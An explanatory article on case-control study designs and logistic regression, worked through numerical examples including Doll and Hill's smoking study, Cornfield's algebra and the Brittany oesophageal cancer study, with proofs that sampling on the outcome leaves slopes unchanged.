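# Case-control designs and rare-events logistic regression

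## Samples enriched with cases: the basic terms

A case-control study investigates what raises or lowers the chance of an outcome, such as a disease, by starting with people who have already had the outcome (the cases). Investigators draw a comparison group (the controls) from the population that the cases came from, and compare how many in each group had previously been exposed to a suspected cause. The design comes from epidemiology, the study of disease in populations. Janet Lane-Claypon's 1926 study of breast cancer appears to be the first modern example, according to the epidemiologist Philip Cole's opening chapter in a 1980 handbook on the method from the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC). Cole reports that by 1979 a directory of current cancer research listed 320 case-control studies, against 143 that followed people forward in time. Political scientists now sample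 wars in much the same way, and advertising companies sample clicks. All these fields usually analyze the data with logistic regression. When cases are very scarce, they can use rare-events logistic regression, which adds corrections for the sampling and for the small number of cases.

### A population of 100,000

In an invented example, investigators follow 100,000 people for one year. A group followed over time is called a cohort. In this cohort, 10,000 people have some exposure, meaning any characteristic or experience whose link with the outcome is in question, such as a job or a gene. The other 90,000 do not. During the year, 40 of the exposed and 90 of the unexposed develop a disease. These 130 people are the cases.

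The risk is the probability that a person develops the disease in the stated period. It is 40 in 10,000, or 0.4%, for the exposed and 90 in 90,000, or 0.1%, for the unexposed, so the risk ratio is 4. The rate is the number of cases divided by the total time people spent under observation while at risk. If the cases fall ill halfway through the year on average and are no longer at risk after that, the exposed contribute 9,980 person-years and have a rate of 4.008 cases per 1,000 person-years. The unexposed have a rate of 1.0005, so the rate ratio is 4.006. The odds are the number of cases divided by the number of non-cases. They are 40 to 9,960 (0.00402) for the exposed and 90 to 89,910 (0.00100) for the unexposed, so the odds ratio is 4.012.

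The risk, rate and odds ratios are nearly equal here because the disease is rare, so removing the cases from the denominator hardly changes it. The ratios differ more when the outcome is common. *Collapsibility in case-control studies* (Pearce, 2026) gives the example of a hypothetical cohort of 40,000 people in which 30% of the exposed and 15% of the unexposed fall ill over ten years. The risk ratio is 2.00, the rate ratio 2.18 and the odds ratio 2.43. Reading that odds ratio as a risk ratio would overstate the effect.

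### Why a random sample is wasteful

Suppose finding out who was exposed requires an interview, and the budget covers 390 people. A simple random sample of 390 would contain half a case on average, and about 60% of such samples would contain none. Sampling 195 exposed and 195 unexposed people instead would raise the expected number of cases only to about one. With either design, nearly the whole budget would go to interviewing people who never fall ill.

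Carazo-Díaz and Prieto-Valiente (2025) quantify the waste with another invented example in *Estudios Caso-Control*. They assume that 10% of young people drink heavily and that this raises their risk of dementia in old age from 1 to 9 per thousand. Interviewing 70 old people with dementia and 70 without gives a 97% chance of a highly significant result. Following 70 young drinkers and 70 non-drinkers for forty years gives a one in ten thousand chance, and reaching 97% would take more than 4,000 people in each group.

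The remedy is to sample on the outcome, so that a person's probability of entering the study depends on whether they became a case. In the population of 100,000, the investigators take all 130 cases and a random 260 of the 99,870 non-cases. These 260 are the controls. About one non-case in ten is exposed, so on average 26 of the controls will be exposed.

| | Cases | Non-cases in the population | Risk | Controls in the sample | Cases as a share of the sample |
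|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed | 40 | 9,960 | 0.40% | 26 | 60.6% |
| Unexposed | 90 | 89,910 | 0.10% | 234 | 27.8% |
| All | 130 | 99,870 | 0.13% | 260 | 33.3% |

Cases make up a third of the sample and 0.13% of the population. The population share is the prevalence, written τ, and the sample share is written ȳ. (Epidemiologists often reserve "prevalence" for people who are ill at a given moment, and call new cases "incidence".) The percentages in the last column depend on how many controls the investigators chose to draw, so they are not risks. With 1,300 controls instead of 260, the figure for the exposed would fall from 60.6% to 23.5% without any change in anyone's health. Developers and evaluators build failure-enriched datasets in the same way, keeping the transcripts in which a model misbehaved and only some of the far more numerous others. The share of failures in such a dataset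 therefore does not measure how often the model fails.

The odds ratio, by contrast, barely changes. In the sample it is (40 × 234) / (26 × 90), or 4.0, which differs slightly from 4.012 only because the controls were rounded to whole people. Drawing controls at random shrinks the numbers of exposed and unexposed non-cases by the same factor, which cancels in the odds ratio.

### Sampling fractions, weights and what can go wrong

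The sampling fraction is the probability that a person of a given kind enters the sample. Here it is 1 for cases and 260/99,870, or about 0.26%, for non-cases. An inverse-probability weight is one divided by this fraction, so each case has a weight of 1 and each control has a weight of about 384, the number of non-cases that control represents. With these weights, the 26 exposed controls represent roughly 9,990 people and the 234 unexposed controls represent roughly 89,880. The weighted risks are then 0.40% for exposed people and 0.10% for unexposed people, matching the risks in the full population.

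The usefulness of a case-enriched sample depends on which quantities it can estimate on its own and what outside information is needed to estimate the rest. In this example, the sample alone gives the odds ratio but not the risks. Estimating the risks requires one number from outside the sample, either the controls' sampling fraction or the prevalence of 0.13%, from which an analyst can calculate that fraction.

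Both answers require that the sampling fractions not depend on exposure, a condition that is often hard to meet. If the investigators reached unexposed non-cases only half as often as exposed ones, they would have 117 unexposed controls instead of 234, and the odds ratio would drop from 4 to 2. In an example from IARC's *Fundamental Measures of Disease Occurrence and Association*, the same mistake hides a real association by reducing an odds ratio of about 2 to 1.02. The danger is greatest with controls from hospitals, since the exposure may be connected with the illnesses that brought them there. According to the 2026 overview *Study Design in Clinical and Epidemiologic Research*, a control should be someone whom the investigators would have counted as a case if the event had happened to that person.

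Even in a perfectly drawn sample, an association does not show that the exposure causes the disease. Confounding is distortion that arises when some other cause of the disease is more or less common among the exposed. Cole's example is the association between mouth cancer and working as a bartender. Heavy drinking and smoking cause mouth cancer, and bartenders do more of both. Suppose the exposure in the population of 100,000 is bar work, and that 5,000 of the 10,000 bar workers drink and smoke heavily, as do 7,500 of the other 90,000 people. Suppose also that the risk is 0.76% for heavy users and 0.04% for everyone else, whatever their job. The bar workers then have 38 + 2 = 40 cases and the others have 57 + 33 = 90, as in the table. The fourfold ratio here is due entirely to the difference in drinking and smoking.

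The confounder had to be strong to do this. In the example, heavy use multiplies the risk by 19 and is six times as common among bar workers. Both figures must exceed 4 for a confounder to fully explain a fourfold risk ratio, a rule that IARC credits to the statistician Jerome Cornfield and colleagues. Confounding also has a different origin from the sampling error described above. IARC's *General Considerations for the Analysis of Case-Control Studies* explains that confounding exists in the population and would appear equally in a full cohort, whereas selection bias comes from how investigators choose cases and controls. Inverse-probability weights based only on case status do not remove confounding, because they reproduce the population in which it exists.

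### Logistic regression

One way to deal with a confounder is to compute the odds ratio separately within groups, such as heavy users and everyone else. This works for one or two factors. With many factors, the groups become so numerous and small that many contain only cases or only controls and contribute nothing. IARC's *Unconditional Logistic Regression for Large Strata* gives this as the reason for moving to a regression model. Such a model describes the whole pattern of risk with a few numbers, so the estimate for each group also uses data from neighbouring groups.

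A straight line is the simplest description, but it suits probabilities badly, because it will sooner or later run below 0 or above 1. Logistic regression avoids this by drawing the line through the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, which can take any value. If P is the probability of being a case and x is 1 for exposed people and 0 for unexposed people, the model is

log(P / (1 − P)) = α + βx.

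The intercept α is the log-odds when x is 0. For the unexposed in the full population this is log(90/89,910), or −6.91. The slope β is the change in log-odds when x rises by one. The exposed have log-odds of −5.52, so the slope is 1.39. A difference between two logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, so the slope is the log of the odds ratio, and e^1.39 gives the odds ratio of 4.0. A log-odds value y corresponds to a probability of e^y / (1 + e^y), which is 0.1% for −6.91.

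Fitting the same model to the 390 people in the sample again gives a slope of 1.39, but the intercept is now −0.96. The sampling has raised the intercept by 5.95, which is the logarithm of 384. An analyst who knows the sampling fractions can subtract this amount from the fitted intercept, which is called the intercept correction.

With one exposure, the coefficients can be calculated directly from the table. In general, a computer finds them by maximum likelihood. For any candidate pair of α and β, the model assigns each person a probability P of being a case. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data, which the program computes by multiplying P for every case and 1 − P for every control. It then adjusts α and β until no further change makes the product larger. In practice it works with the logarithm of the product, because multiplying hundreds of fractions gives an unmanageably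 small number.

In the sample, a model with no slope gives everybody a probability of one third and has a log-likelihood of −248.2. The best-fitting model gives probabilities of 60.6% and 27.8% and has a log-likelihood of −235.7. The observed data are about 280,000 times as probable under the second model as under the first. Statisticians usually double the difference between the log-likelihoods, which gives 25.1 here, and compare the result with the values that chance alone would produce. If the exposure had no association with the disease, the result would exceed 3.84 only one time in twenty.

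Each additional factor adds a term with its own slope, and every slope is then a log odds ratio with the other factors held fixed. If a model of the confounded population includes both bar work and heavy use, the slope for bar work falls from 1.39 to 0, and the slope for heavy use is 2.95, an odds ratio of about 19. This adjustment is possible only if someone recorded who drank and smoked.

### How much the discarded non-cases were worth

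Leaving out 99,610 people loses only a modest amount of precision. The variance of an estimated log odds ratio is approximately the sum of one divided by each of the four counts in the table. For the whole population that is 1/40 + 1/90 + 1/9,960 + 1/89,910, or 0.0362, and the two groups of cases account for 0.0361 of it. Almost all the uncertainty therefore comes from there being only 130 cases. Data on all 100,000 people would give a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio of 2.8 to 5.8, and the sample of 390 gives 2.3 to 6.9.

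Wang (2020), in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*, proved that when cases become an ever smaller share of a growing dataset, the variance of the logistic estimates shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of cases, not records. An analyst can therefore discard most of the non-cases and lose no precision in the limit, provided the sample keeps every case and many more controls than cases. Keeping only about as many controls as cases reduces precision, though the estimates still improve at the same rate as cases accumulate. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-invariant Optimal Sampling for Rare-events Data with Sparse Models*, extended the result to settings where the analyst must also select the few relevant predictors from many, and found that precision again depends on the number of cases.

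A study with a budget has to limit the number of controls per case. In the example, one control per case would give an interval of 2.0 to 7.9, four would give 2.5 to 6.4, and ten would give 2.6 to 6.1. Cole advises using no more than about four, because more would add little statistical power, unless the data are inexpensive or already in a computer file.

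## Smoking and lung cancer: the odds ratio

Recorded deaths from lung cancer in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Some doctors put the increase down to better diagnosis, while others suspected tobacco, or air polluted by car exhaust, tarred roads and coal fires. In *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung*, Doll and Hill (1950) looked for a cause with a case-control study of hospital patients. Richard Doll was a physician at the Medical Research Council's Statistical Research Unit in London, and Austin Bradford Hill was the medical statistician who directed it.

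### The London hospitals

Twenty London hospitals agreed to notify the investigators of patients admitted with cancer of the lung, stomach, colon or rectum. Almoners (hospital social workers) then interviewed these patients from a set list of questions. For each lung cancer patient, the almoner also interviewed a patient who did not have cancer, was of the same sex and five-year age group, and was in the same hospital at about the same time.

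The hospitals sent 2,370 notifications between April 1948 and October 1949. Excluding people aged 75 or over and those whose diagnoses doctors had already corrected left 2,140 patients. The almoners did not interview 408 of them, mostly because the patients had gone home, were too ill or had died; none refused. After the hospitals settled the final diagnoses, the study had 709 lung cancer patients and 709 controls, with 649 men in each group.

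Doll and Hill defined a smoker as anyone who had ever smoked at least one cigarette a day for a year. They classified smokers by how much they smoked before the present illness, or before giving up, because illness can make people cut down. The table shows their counts for men, with pipe tobacco converted to cigarettes. The last column gives the odds ratios calculated from these counts.

| Cigarettes a day | Lung cancer patients | Controls | Odds ratio against non-smokers |
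|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 27 | 1 |
| 1–4 | 33 | 55 | 8.1 |
| 5–14 | 250 | 293 | 11.5 |
| 15–24 | 196 | 190 | 13.9 |
| 25–49 | 136 | 71 | 25.9 |
| 50 or more | 32 | 13 | 33.2 |
| All smokers | 647 | 622 | 14.0 |

Nearly every man in the study had smoked, so the percentages of smokers were similar, at 99.7% of the cases and 95.8% of the controls. The odds of having smoked differed far more. There were 647 smokers and 2 non-smokers among the cases, or 323.5 to 1, and 622 smokers and 27 non-smokers among the controls, or 23.0 to 1. The ratio of these odds is 14.0. For women, who smoked much less, there were 41 smokers and 19 non-smokers among the cases and 28 smokers and 32 non-smokers among the controls, which gives an odds ratio of 2.5.

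The odds ratio of 14.0 is imprecise because only two of the 649 male cases were non-smokers. If one more had been a non-smoker, the odds ratio would have been 9.3. San Jose State University's *KEY (Case-Control Studies)*, an answer key for a statistics exercise, gives an exact 95% confidence interval of 3.5 to 122.2. Chance is still a poor explanation for the difference, since Doll and Hill calculated that a difference this large would occur by chance less than once in a million times. The increase in odds with the amount smoked is more reliable than the 14.0 because it does not depend on the two non-smokers. Men who smoked 25 to 49 cigarettes a day had 3.2 times the odds of men who smoked one to four.

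The interviewers could have biased the results, because they knew where the cancer was in all but 61 of the 1,732 patients they interviewed as cancer cases and might have pressed lung cancer patients harder about smoking. Doll and Hill checked this using 209 patients whom the interviewers had wrongly believed to have lung cancer. Of these, 35 were non-smokers, compared with about 37 expected from the habits of the other patients without lung cancer, allowing for age and sex. The interviewers' belief had therefore not noticeably changed what they wrote down.

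The controls posed a harder problem because they were also ill. Among patients with diseases other than lung cancer, Doll and Hill found no significant difference in smoking between disease groups. However, later studies cited by IARC found that smoking raises the risk of heart disease. Including patients with illnesses caused by smoking would put too many smokers among the controls. This would make the odds ratio too low, which could hide an association with lung cancer but not create one.

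In the United States, Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham published a parallel study the same year. According to Doll and Hill's summary, only 1.3% of 605 men with the main types of lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 14.6% of other male hospital patients of similar ages. Those percentages give an odds ratio of 13.0.

### Why the sample seemed to hold no rates

The usual view in 1950 was that such a study could show a difference in smoking habits, but that separate samples of cases and controls held no information about rates of disease. This view is understandable because the percentage of people with the disease in a case-enriched sample is not their risk. In the London sample, 51% of the 1,269 men who smoked had lung cancer, compared with 7% of the 29 nonsmokers. Even the ratio of these percentages, 7.4, depends on the number of controls, and would have been 12.8 with ten controls per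 case.

To estimate how the risk of lung cancer varied with smoking, Doll and Hill assumed that the patients without lung cancer who lived in Greater London smoked like other Londoners. They used these patients to estimate how many people in the city smoked each amount, then divided the number of lung cancer patients who smoked that amount by the estimate. Averaged over ages 45 to 74, the risk was 6 times that of non-smokers for people smoking about 3 cigarettes a day, 19 times for about 10, 26 times for about 20, 49 times for about 35 and 65 times for about 60. Doll and Hill called the assumptions speculative and stressed that their figures could at best be proportional to the risks.

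### Cornfield's answer

Jerome Cornfield, a statistician at the US National Institutes of Health, gave the general argument in *A Method of Estimating Comparative Rates from Clinical Data* (1951). He restated it in a few lines of algebra in *A Statistical Problem Arising from Retrospective Studies* (1956). By the 1970s, the epidemiologist Miettinen was describing the 1951 paper's results as the classical principles of the field.

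It starts with the whole population, in which the prevalence is τ. Let p₁ be the share of cases who smoke and p₂ the share of non-cases who smoke. The population then divides into four groups:

| | Cases | Non-cases |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers | p₁τ | p₂(1 − τ) |
| Non-smokers | (1 − p₁)τ | (1 − p₂)(1 − τ) |

The odds of disease come from dividing along each row. They are p₁τ / [p₂(1 − τ)] for smokers and (1 − p₁)τ / [(1 − p₂)(1 − τ)] for non-smokers. Both contain the factor τ / (1 − τ), which disappears when one is divided by the other:

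odds ratio = p₁(1 − p₂) / [(1 − p₁)p₂].

The expression now depends only on the smoking habits of cases and non-cases. Dividing down the columns gives the same expression, because the odds of having smoked are p₁ / (1 − p₁) among the cases and p₂ / (1 − p₂) among the non-cases, and the first divided by the second is the odds ratio for exposure. The odds ratio for disease, which investigators want, therefore equals one they can estimate from separate samples of cases and controls. The equality is exact however common the disease is.

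The sampling fractions cancel here, as they did in the population of 100,000. If a population has a smokers and c non-smokers among the cases, and b smokers and d non-smokers among the non-cases, a study that samples a fraction f₁ of the cases and f₀ of the non-cases has an odds ratio of about (f₁a × f₀d) / (f₀b × f₁c), or ad / bc. Doll and Hill did not know what fraction of London's men without lung cancer their 649 controls represented, but they did not need it to estimate the odds ratio. With ten times as many controls and the same proportion of smokers among them, the ratio would still have been 14.0.

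### When the odds ratio approximates the risk ratio

Rarity matters only for the last step, in which the odds ratio stands in for the ratio of risks. If the risk is R₁ for exposed people and R₀ for unexposed people, then

odds ratio = (R₁ / R₀) × (1 − R₀) / (1 − R₁).

The second factor is close to 1 when both risks are small. The table shows what happens as they grow:

| Risk among the unexposed | Odds ratio if the risk ratio is 2 | Risk ratio if the odds ratio is 14 |
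|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.00 | 13.8 |
| 10% | 2.25 | 6.1 |
| 30% | 3.50 | 2.9 |

An odds ratio of 14 means nearly fourteen times the risk if a disease affects one unexposed person in a thousand. If it affects 30% of the unexposed, the same odds ratio means that it affects 86% of the exposed, which is less than three times the risk.

For the odds ratio to approximate the risk ratio, the disease has to be rare in both the exposed and unexposed groups, not just overall. In a population of 100,000, suppose 1,000 exposed people have a risk of 50% and the other 99,000 have a risk of 5%. Only 5.5% of the population falls ill, yet the risk ratio is 10 and the odds ratio is 19. Lung cancer easily meets this condition because few people develop it in any one year, even among heavy smokers. For more common outcomes, investigators can avoid the approximation by selecting controls as each case arises.

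The odds ratio can describe different risks. Cornfield distinguished the risks of developing a disease, having it at a given time and dying from it. A study that collects existing patients compares how many people have the disease, which depends partly on how long patients live. For lung cancer in the 1950s, the distinction made little difference because most patients died and the time from detection to death varied little.

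### Separate rates for smokers and non-smokers

Cornfield's second result was that case-control data can give the rate of disease in each group if we also know the rate in the whole population. Suppose that 60 of every 100,000 men develop lung cancer in a year, and that the men in the London study represent the cases and non-cases in that population. Of the 60 cases, 99.7% smoke, which makes 59.8 smokers and 0.2 non-smokers. Of the 99,940 other men, 95.8% smoke, which makes about 95,780 smokers and 4,160 non-smokers. The yearly rate is then 62.4 per 100,000 for smokers and 4.4 per 100,000 for non-smokers.

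These rates show a difference of 58 cases a year per 100,000 men, which the odds ratio does not. If the disease were ten times rarer, the odds ratio would still be 14, but the difference would be only about 6. The calculation requires a stronger assumption about the controls than the sampling argument alone, because their smoking habits have to match those of the population to which the outside rate applies. Modern models of absolute risk extend the same idea to many risk factors.

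### Fisher's objection

This algebra doesn't explain why smokers had more lung cancer. Doll and Hill acknowledged that an association would also appear if the disease led people to smoke, or if smoking and the disease had a common cause. They rejected the first explanation because the patients had always started smoking before their symptoms began. They could not think of a common cause that would lead people both to smoke and to develop cancer 20 to 50 years later.

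Ronald Fisher, the statistician and geneticist who had introduced random assignment into experiments, thought they had dismissed these explanations too soon. In *Cancer and Smoking*, a 1957 letter to the *British Medical Journal*, he suggested that a precancerous condition with chronic inflammation might encourage people to smoke, or that a person's genes might influence both smoking and lung cancer. He argued for the genetic explanation again in *Lung Cancer and Cigarettes* (1958).

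Fisher had some evidence from male twins in Germany. Identical twins were clearly more alike in their smoking habits than non-identical twins, which suggests that heredity affects smoking. He also pointed out that in the London study, 61.6% of the lung cancer patients who smoked said they inhaled, against 67.2% of the controls who smoked. The odds ratio is 0.78, as if inhaling protected them. Doll and Hill had already reported this difference, and found that it became insignificant when they compared the cases with all the other patients and allowed for age and sex. But inhaling still seemed to have no effect, which was awkward for their conclusion about smoking and lung cancer.

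A larger sample or better-chosen controls could not have answered the genetic objection, because confounding by a gene would exist in the population itself.

### How strong a common cause would have to be

Cornfield and five colleagues replied in 1959 by asking how strong such a gene would have to be. Suppose smoking is harmless and a gene multiplies the risk of lung cancer by g. Let b₁ be the share of smokers who carry it and b₀ the share of non-smokers who do. The risk ratio R between smokers and non-smokers is then

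R = [1 + b₁(g − 1)] / [1 + b₀(g − 1)],

which rearranges to

b₁ / b₀ = R + (R − 1) / [b₀(g − 1)].

The last term is positive whenever smokers have the higher risk and the gene is harmful, so to explain the association the gene must be more than R times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. This is the rule applied earlier to bar work. The 1959 paper put the excess risk of cigarette smokers at ninefold. If 5% of non-smokers carried a gene that multiplied the risk by 20, then 87% of smokers would have to carry it, about 17 times the proportion among non-smokers. If more than one non-smoker in nine carried the gene, it could not explain the association however dangerous it was, because more than 100% of smokers would have to carry it.

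The twin data fell well short of this. They were evidence that genes had some influence on smoking, but not that any gene was nine times as common among smokers or that the genes involved affected lung cancer. According to an annotated bibliography by the statistician Milo Schield, Fisher never replied to the argument.

The strength of this argument depends on how well investigators know the risk ratio. The data on London men would not have been enough alone, because at the lower end of their confidence interval, a gene would need to be only 3.5 times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers to explain the association. By 1956 Cornfield could list 14 studies that all found a higher risk among smokers, though their estimates ranged from 1.2 to 36.4. He and his colleagues also relied on the agreement between the epidemiological studies and laboratory experiments, and on the fact that nobody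 had proposed a strong enough common cause.

That last point is a judgement about plausibility, and the inequality cannot rule out a strong enough cause that nobody has thought of. The epidemiologist Jan Vandenbroucke said so in a 2009 commentary that Schield quotes, adding that more candidates come to mind when the relative risk is small. A factor that quadruples the risk is enough to produce a risk ratio of 1.5 if 47% of exposed people and 20% of unexposed people have it. Vandenbroucke concluded that small associations may need more support from repeated studies and from research on biological mechanisms, not that they are false.

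## Oesophageal cancer in Brittany: logistic regression on case-control data

Cornfield's algebra deals with one yes-or-no exposure. Most diseases have several suspected causes, often measured in amounts, and investigators want to know the effect of each with the others held fixed. Logistic regression can estimate these effects, but statisticians developed it for cohorts, and case-control studies select people by outcome. A French study of cancer of the oesophagus, or gullet, shows why the model still works.

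### Heavy drinking in Ille-et-Vilaine

Tuyns and colleagues published the study in 1977. Their cases were 200 men diagnosed between January 1972 and April 1974 at hospitals in Ille-et-Vilaine, a department of Brittany. As controls, they drew 778 men from the communes' electoral lists, and 775 gave enough information. Because these controls came from the general population, the study avoided the problem that Doll and Hill had with hospital patients. Interviewers asked both groups detailed questions about food, tobacco and each type of alcoholic drink.

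In *Classical Methods of Analysis of Grouped Data*, a chapter of IARC's 1980 handbook, Breslow and Day first divided the men into two groups at 80 grams of alcohol a day, about a litre of wine.

| Alcohol per day | Cases | Controls | Cases as a share of the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 g or more | 96 | 109 | 46.8% |
| Less than 80 g | 104 | 666 | 13.5% |
| All | 200 | 775 | 20.5% |

The odds ratio is (96 × 666) / (104 × 109), or 5.64, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.0 to 8.0.

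The cases were about ten years older than the controls on average, and most cancers become much more common with age. If older men also drank more, age could explain part of the association. IARC checked this with a logistic model that had a separate intercept for each of six age groups and one slope for heavy drinking. The slope was 1.67, which gives an odds ratio of 5.31 and an interval of 3.7 to 7.7. Adjusting for age made little difference because age was almost uncorrelated with drinking among the controls.

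### Alcohol and tobacco in one model

Four levels of alcohol, four levels of tobacco and six age groups give 96 combinations. Eight of them contained nobody, and 200 cases are far too few to estimate a separate risk for each of the other 88. The model instead adds one term each for a man's age group, drinking and smoking. The odds ratios below compare each level with the lowest.

| Alcohol per day | Odds ratio | Tobacco per day | Odds ratio |
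|---|---|---|---|
| 0–39 g | 1 | 0–9 g | 1 |
| 40–79 g | 4.2 | 10–19 g | 1.6 |
| 80–119 g | 7.2 | 20–29 g | 1.7 |
| 120 g or more | 36.6 | 30 g or more | 5.2 |

Adding effects on the log-odds scale multiplies their odds ratios. According to the model, men in the top group for both habits therefore had 36.6 × 5.2, or about 190, times the odds of men in the lowest group for both. This figure assumes that the two effects multiply. IARC tested that assumption by adding a term that let the effect of tobacco change steadily with the amount of alcohol. Twice the log-likelihood rose by only 0.97, below the 3.84 needed for significance. The model fitted worst in the group with the lowest consumption of both, which had 9 cases against a predicted 13.7. If that gap was not due to chance, the true odds ratios for the other groups are even larger.

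A simpler model treats alcohol and tobacco consumption as continuous variables and fits nearly as well with four fewer coefficients. Each additional 10 grams a day multiplies the odds by 1.29 for alcohol and by 1.51 for tobacco. IARC also fitted a separate slope for each type of drink. The slopes for beer, cider and wine were close to the slope for total alcohol, which suggests that alcohol itself raises the risk, rather than some impurity in one drink. The slopes for aperitifs and digestives did not differ significantly from zero, but few men drank much of either.

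### Why sampling leaves the slopes unchanged

To get these results, IARC fitted the model as if the 975 men were a cohort, with being a case as the outcome. The first part of the justification is a short calculation. Let P(x) be the probability that a man in the population with predictors x is a case. The population follows the logistic model

log[P(x) / (1 − P(x))] = α + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Suppose that the study includes a fraction f₁ of all cases and a fraction f₀ of all non-cases, whatever their predictors. Among men with predictors x, the proportion who are cases and enter the sample is f₁P(x). The proportion who are non-cases and enter it is f₀[1 − P(x)]. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a sampled man with these predictors is a case is the first proportion divided by the sum of the two:

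P\*(x) = f₁P(x) / {f₁P(x) + f₀[1 − P(x)]}.

The probability that he is a control has the same denominator:

1 − P\*(x) = f₀[1 − P(x)] / {f₁P(x) + f₀[1 − P(x)]}.

Dividing the first by the second removes the denominator and leaves the odds in the sample:

P\*(x) / [1 − P\*(x)] = (f₁/f₀) × P(x) / [1 − P(x)].

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log[P\*(x) / (1 − P\*(x))] = log(f₁/f₀) + α + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

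Sampling multiplies every man's odds by the same number, f₁/f₀. The sample therefore follows a logistic model with the same slopes as the population but a different intercept, β₀ = α + log(f₁/f₀).

### Correcting the intercept

Investigators often do not know the two sampling fractions, but they can work out the ratio from the prevalence τ and the share of cases in the sample ȳ. If the population has N people and the sample has n, then f₁ = ȳn / (τN) and f₀ = (1 − ȳ)n / [(1 − τ)N]. Dividing one by the other cancels n and N, so the population intercept is

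α = β₀ − log[((1 − τ)/τ) × (ȳ/(1 − ȳ))].

Suppose, for illustration, that one man in a thousand in Ille-et-Vilaine developed the disease during the 28 months of recruitment, so that τ is 0.001. The term in square brackets is then 999 × (200/775), or 257.8, and its logarithm is 5.55. If the hospitals found every case, the department would have had 200,000 men, and the investigators would have interviewed about one non-case in 258.

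In a model with heavy drinking as the only predictor, the fitted intercept is log(104/666), or −1.86, and the slope is 1.73. Subtracting 5.55 gives a corrected intercept of −7.41. The estimated risk over the recruitment period is 0.06% for men who drank less than 80 grams a day and 0.34% for those who drank more. Without the correction, the model would give 13.5% and 46.8%, which are the shares of cases in each group of the sample. The accuracy of the corrected risks depends on τ. If the true prevalence were 0.002, both risks would be about twice as high, but the slope would still be 1.73.

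### What Anderson, Prentice and Pyke proved

The calculation shows that the sample follows a logistic model with the right slopes, but not that ordinary fitting gives good estimates or correct standard errors. The ordinary likelihood treats each person's case status as an independent chance event. In most case-control studies, however, investigators fix the numbers of cases and controls in advance, and chance determines their predictor values.

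The likelihood for such a design multiplies the probabilities of the predictors given case status. For a case, this probability is

P(x)h(x) / τ,

where h(x) is the proportion of the population with predictors x. The prevalence τ is the average of P(x) over the population, so it depends on the intercept, the slopes and h. Maximizing this likelihood seems to require estimating the whole joint distribution of age, drinking and smoking, and could in principle produce different slopes.

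With a single yes-or-no exposure, the two approaches give the same result. The variance of the log odds ratio is 1/96 + 1/104 + 1/109 + 1/666, and the standard error is therefore 0.175, whether the investigators fixed the numbers of cases and controls or the numbers of heavy and light drinkers.

J. A. Anderson proved a more general result in *Separate Sample Logistic Discrimination* (1972). If every predictor takes a finite number of values, and the analyst assumes nothing about how common those values are, maximizing the full case-control likelihood gives the same slopes as fitting an ordinary logistic model.

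The reason is easier to see if we describe the data using the sample instead of the population. Let q(x) be the distribution of predictors that the design produces in cases and controls together. A case then has predictors x with probability P\*(x)q(x)/ȳ, and a control has them with probability [1 − P\*(x)]q(x)/(1 − ȳ). Multiplying these probabilities over everyone in the study gives the ordinary logistic likelihood times the product of all the q(x), divided by a constant. P\* and q are then linked only by the requirement that the average of P\*(x) over q equal ȳ, because the investigators fixed the share of cases.

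Without that restriction, we could maximize the two parts separately. The ordinary logistic estimates maximize the first part, and giving each of the 975 men a weight of 1/975 maximizes the second. Imposing the restriction doesn't change these solutions, because the fitted probabilities in a logistic model with an intercept always add up to the number of cases. In the drinking example, 205 men have a fitted probability of 46.8% and 770 have one of 13.5%, so the probabilities add up to 200, the number of cases.

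Prentice and Pyke (1979), in *Logistic Disease Incidence Models and Case-Control Studies*, extended Anderson's proof to predictors that can take any value, such as grams of alcohol, which had 163 different values in the Brittany data. They also proved that the ordinary model gives correct large-sample standard errors for the log odds ratios. Investigators could therefore analyze case-control data with any standard logistic regression program.

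The ordinary formula overstates the standard error of the intercept when the numbers of cases and controls are fixed and τ is known, because it includes chance variation in the number of cases, which the design has removed. In the drinking example, an ordinary program would report 0.105, but the correct value is 0.069.

The proofs also rely on large samples. Prentice and Pyke recommended the method for studies with reasonably large strata. When IARC adjusted only for age, the ordinary estimate for the heaviest drinkers was 39.7, while a method better suited to small strata gave 34.9. Small samples tend to exaggerate logistic slopes, a bias that rare-events corrections are meant to remove.

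### Whether another method could do better

Breslow, Robins and Wellner (2000), in *On the semi-parametric efficiency of logistic regression under case-control sampling*, showed that ordinary logistic regression does not waste information, which correct standard errors alone would not guarantee. In large samples, it has the smallest variance of any well-behaved estimator that assumes the logistic model and nothing about the distribution of the predictors. Robins and two other colleagues had already given a proof in 1994, as part of a longer work on missing data. The 2000 paper supplied the details and a new proof by direct calculation.

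The argument uses two descriptions of the same data. The first gives the distribution of predictors and the probability of disease at each predictor value. The second gives the share of cases and the distribution of predictors among cases and among controls. If the share of cases can take any value, both descriptions cover the same set of possibilities, so the best estimator of the slopes under one is also the best under the other. In a case-control study the investigators choose the share of cases, but knowing it does not improve the slope estimates, because by itself it carries no information about the slopes.

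An analyst could get smaller standard errors by making stronger assumptions. Early cohort studies of heart disease assumed that predictors such as blood pressure and cholesterol had normal distributions with the same spread in sick and healthy people. The slopes then follow directly from the group averages. IARC advised against using this method to estimate relative risks, because the results can be badly biased if the assumption is false. It would be a poor choice for the Brittany data, because many of the men were non-smokers and a few drank very heavily.

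### Selection that depends on the predictors

The calculation above used the same f₁ for every case and the same f₀ for every non-case. If these fractions vary with the predictors, the log-odds in the sample contain the term log[f₁(x)/f₀(x)], which the fitted slopes partly absorb. If heavy drinkers on the electoral lists had been half as likely as other men to agree to an interview, while all the cases took part, the slope for heavy drinking would be too high by log 2, or 0.69, even after the intercept was corrected.

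Only the ratio of the two fractions matters. If heavy drinkers were half as likely as others to take part, among both cases and controls, the slope would still be correct. The fractions can also differ between strata, such as age groups, if the model gives each stratum its own intercept. Those intercepts absorb the differences, so the slopes for alcohol and tobacco keep the same interpretation.

### Models other than the logistic

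Slope invariance is a property of multiplicative-intercept models, in which the intercept enters the odds as a multiplying factor. In the logistic model, the odds are e^α times a factor that depends on the predictors, so multiplying the odds by f₁/f₀ changes only e^α.

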